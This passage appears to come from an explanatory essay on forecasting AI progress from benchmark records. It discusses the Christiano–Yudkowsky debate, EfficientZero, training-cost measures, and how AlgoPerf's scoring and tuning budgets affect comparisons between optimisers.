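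Both men accepted that an important invention may be hard to see on a chart. Christiano doubted that the transformer was very visible on a graph of translation quality over time. Yudkowsky replied that an older technique for training deep networks probably wasn't visible either, though he thought modern results would be hard to reproduce without the advances of that period. Christiano based his forecasts on how well systems worked and how fast they were improving, and whether a step counted as fundamentally new made little difference to them.

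Christiano offered to bet on future benchmark results, including how far new papers would beat the record. A bet on that margin could not settle the dispute if early stopping is common, because narrow margins would favour Christiano even if attainable scores moved in leaps. A fairer bet would be on a quantity that authors can't keep low by stopping once they have a publishable result.

Yudkowsky also argued that a few quiet months can't show which view is right, because even jumpy progress looks slow almost all the time. He expected that, if he was right, Christiano would gain a little credit in most weeks and lose it again once every year or two. A forecaster should therefore judge the two views over many benchmarks and several years.

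Commenters on the conversation raised two further problems with extending a trend. One argued that a fundamentally new idea needs so much detailed work that its first version often beats the record only slightly. The record then improves faster, so the break appears in the curve's slope rather than its height. Another replied that new ideas usually start out worse than the existing method, and that in large fields people invest heavily in them before they take the lead. A forecaster could then track both methods and estimate when their scores will cross, but not from the record curve, which leaves out the new method until it is ahead.

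The other problem is defining the field. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but the wider field of flight, including balloons and airships, was somewhat crowded. After any jump, a defender of gradual progress could define the field narrowly enough to call it uncrowded. The claim is testable only if the forecaster defines the field beforehand.

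### How much does it cost to match the record?

One quantity that early stopping distorts less is the training cost at which a new method matches the old record. Suppose the old system reached an error of 5.0% after 30 days of training. A new one reaches 5.0% after six days and 4.85% after eight, and its authors stop there. The record margin is only 0.15 points, but the method has cut the cost of matching the record by a factor of

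30 / 6 = 5.

Work done after the sixth day of that run cannot change this figure. Batch normalisation gave a large saving despite a small margin. With the accompanying changes, a network using it needed only about a fourteenth as many steps to match the same network without it. Stopping early still affects the figure somewhat, because more tuning might have reduced the six days to four.

Yudkowsky proposed a similar measure during the conversation, in response to a system called EfficientZero. It had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play, and scored 170% to 180% higher than the previous record. He thought at first that this result, if true, contradicted Christiano's view outright. But he considered the percentages almost meaningless as a measure of the advance, and wanted to know how much more data or computation the previous record-holder would have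 needed to match EfficientZero's scores.

The writer Gwern estimated that an earlier system, MuZero, would have needed about four times as many frames. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought improvements of about fourfold and twofold, so another factor of four was not shocking. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was normal for software and conceded that Christiano had won "a Bayes point", or credit for having given a higher probability to what happened. The result had looked like a leap as a percentage, but it was an ordinary improvement when they measured it as a reduction in frames.

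The episode also shows how hard this measure is to apply:

- **The old method may never catch up.** Rohin Shah, another participant, noted that Atari scores often level off with more training, which makes the comparison noisy. Gwern had extended a line on a graph, and EfficientZero's first author told Yudkowsky that the team had lacked the time and resources to measure the answer.
- **The comparison needs the right predecessor.** Christiano pointed out that MuZero had not held the record on this task. A smaller academic group's system had, and he thought that simply combining the two would already have beaten it by a lot.
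- **A saving in one resource may increase the use of another.** Christiano expected such a combination to need fewer frames but more computation.

Christiano's earlier factors were also guesses, and they covered only two years. AI Impacts had a similar difficulty with AlexNet, where its estimate of the jump's size depended on a trend drawn through two points.

Measuring a new method at the old record is more practical than Yudkowsky's version because it needs only the new system's training log and how much training the old result took. Neither version shows the best score the new method can reach, since it may reach 5.0% five times as fast and then stop improving.

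### Races to a fixed score

Time-to-result benchmarks set a target score and rank entries by the training time needed to reach it. An early example, DAWNBench, measured how long it took to train a network to near-record accuracy. MLPerf Training also measures how fast systems train a model to a target quality, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. Because it compares whole systems, a faster result may come from better hardware rather than a better method.

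Speed-ups measured separately may not multiply when combined. Stanford DAWN's *Deep Learning Pitfalls Encountered while Developing DAWNBench* describes a test of two ways to train a residual network faster. Skipping random layers during training should have made it 1.25 times as fast, and using four processors should have made it four times as fast. Together they should have made it five times as fast, but the team measured only 1.62 times. A forecaster who multiplied the published speed-ups would have predicted about three times the actual gain.

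AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, is designed to separate the effect of better methods from that of better hardware and larger networks. Its organisers fix the processors, datasets, networks, target scores and time limits. Entrants can change how training updates the weights, how it selects data, and how many examples it processes at once. Under one set of rules, entrants supply a range of settings, and the organisers try five of them on each task and count the fastest. Under the self-tuning rules, an entry must adjust its own settings without outside help, and any time this takes counts as training time.

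An entry's score depends on how its time on each task compares with the fastest entry's. In the first competition, times more than four times the fastest earned nothing. The score for one task was therefore

(4 − r) / 3,

where r is the entry's time divided by the fastest time, and zero if r was above 4 or the entry missed the target. An entry that is fastest on one task, takes twice as long as the leader on another, and fails a third scores 1, 0.67 and 0, for an average of 0.56. Slower entries gain from every second they save, so they have reason to keep improving. The fastest entry on a task can't raise its own score there any further.

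The first competition attracted 18 entries from 10 teams. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner under the external tuning rules, Distributed Shampoo, trained networks about 28% faster on average than a strong baseline. Schedule-Free AdamW won under the self-tuning rules, where it was about 8% faster than a separate baseline.

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, which cover nine tasks and 13 self-tuning entries. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first again, although it reached the target on only six tasks. The second-place entry was nominally a newer optimiser, AdEMAMix, but its settings introduced the new feature over 500,000 steps, and training ended long before the feature had much effect. In practice, the entry was a well-tuned AdamW, the standard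 optimiser. A version that did use the feature came twelfth.

These results show no sign of a hidden leap in training methods that work without tuning. The best entries were a revised version of the previous winner and, by accident, a standard method. But 13 entries are a small sample, and the scores don't measure progress between the two competitions, because each score is relative to the other entries and the organisers had changed the processors and time limits and added a language-modelling task. A forecaster who wanted a curve over several years would have to rerun old and new methods under the same conditions, which takes a lot of computing time. Scoring the first competition took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight processors each.

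AlgoPerf's targets also create a new threshold, because an entry that just misses a target gets no credit for that task. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made all the targets 12% easier, the optimiser Muon rose from sixth place to first. The size of the saving also depends on the target. With targets 10% easier, the baseline needed only about 5% of its original time on the advert-click prediction task, but about 75% on the language-modelling task. A forecast based on one target may therefore be badly wrong for a slightly different one.

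### How much tuning is equal tuning?

When researchers rerun old and new methods with equal tuning, the result depends on how much tuning they allow. For the 2026 report, the AlgoPerf team tried 100 combinations of settings for each of four methods. They divided each task's time limit by the time a method needed to reach the target, so a ratio of 2 means the method needed half the limit. For some runs that didn't reach the target, they estimated the time by extending the training curve.

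| Method | Best single combination for all nine tasks | Best combination for each task |
|---|---|---|
| NAdamW, a variant of AdamW | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| DiLoCo | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 |

With one combination for every task, NAdamW was slightly ahead. With separate tuning for each task, Muon led by a wide margin. DiLoCo did best when the researchers could try no more than five combinations. Each comparison gave the methods equal tuning, but the winner was different each time. The right comparison for a forecaster depends on how people will use the method. Someone training one very large model may get only a few attempts, while a team with a small network can try hundreds.

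An outsider could also easily underestimate a method by rerunning it with ordinary settings and a simple program. The team tested two versions of Muon, and the better one scored 0.42 on the leaderboard's scale, while the other scored 0.28. About four fifths of the difference came from better settings, and most of the rest came from dividing the calculations among the processors instead of repeating them on each one.

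Researchers usually do these reruns years later, when the results can show that an old curve hid a jump but can't help anyone predict the next one. To inform a forecast, someone would have to rerun a method with several different amounts of tuning soon after it narrowly beat the previous record.
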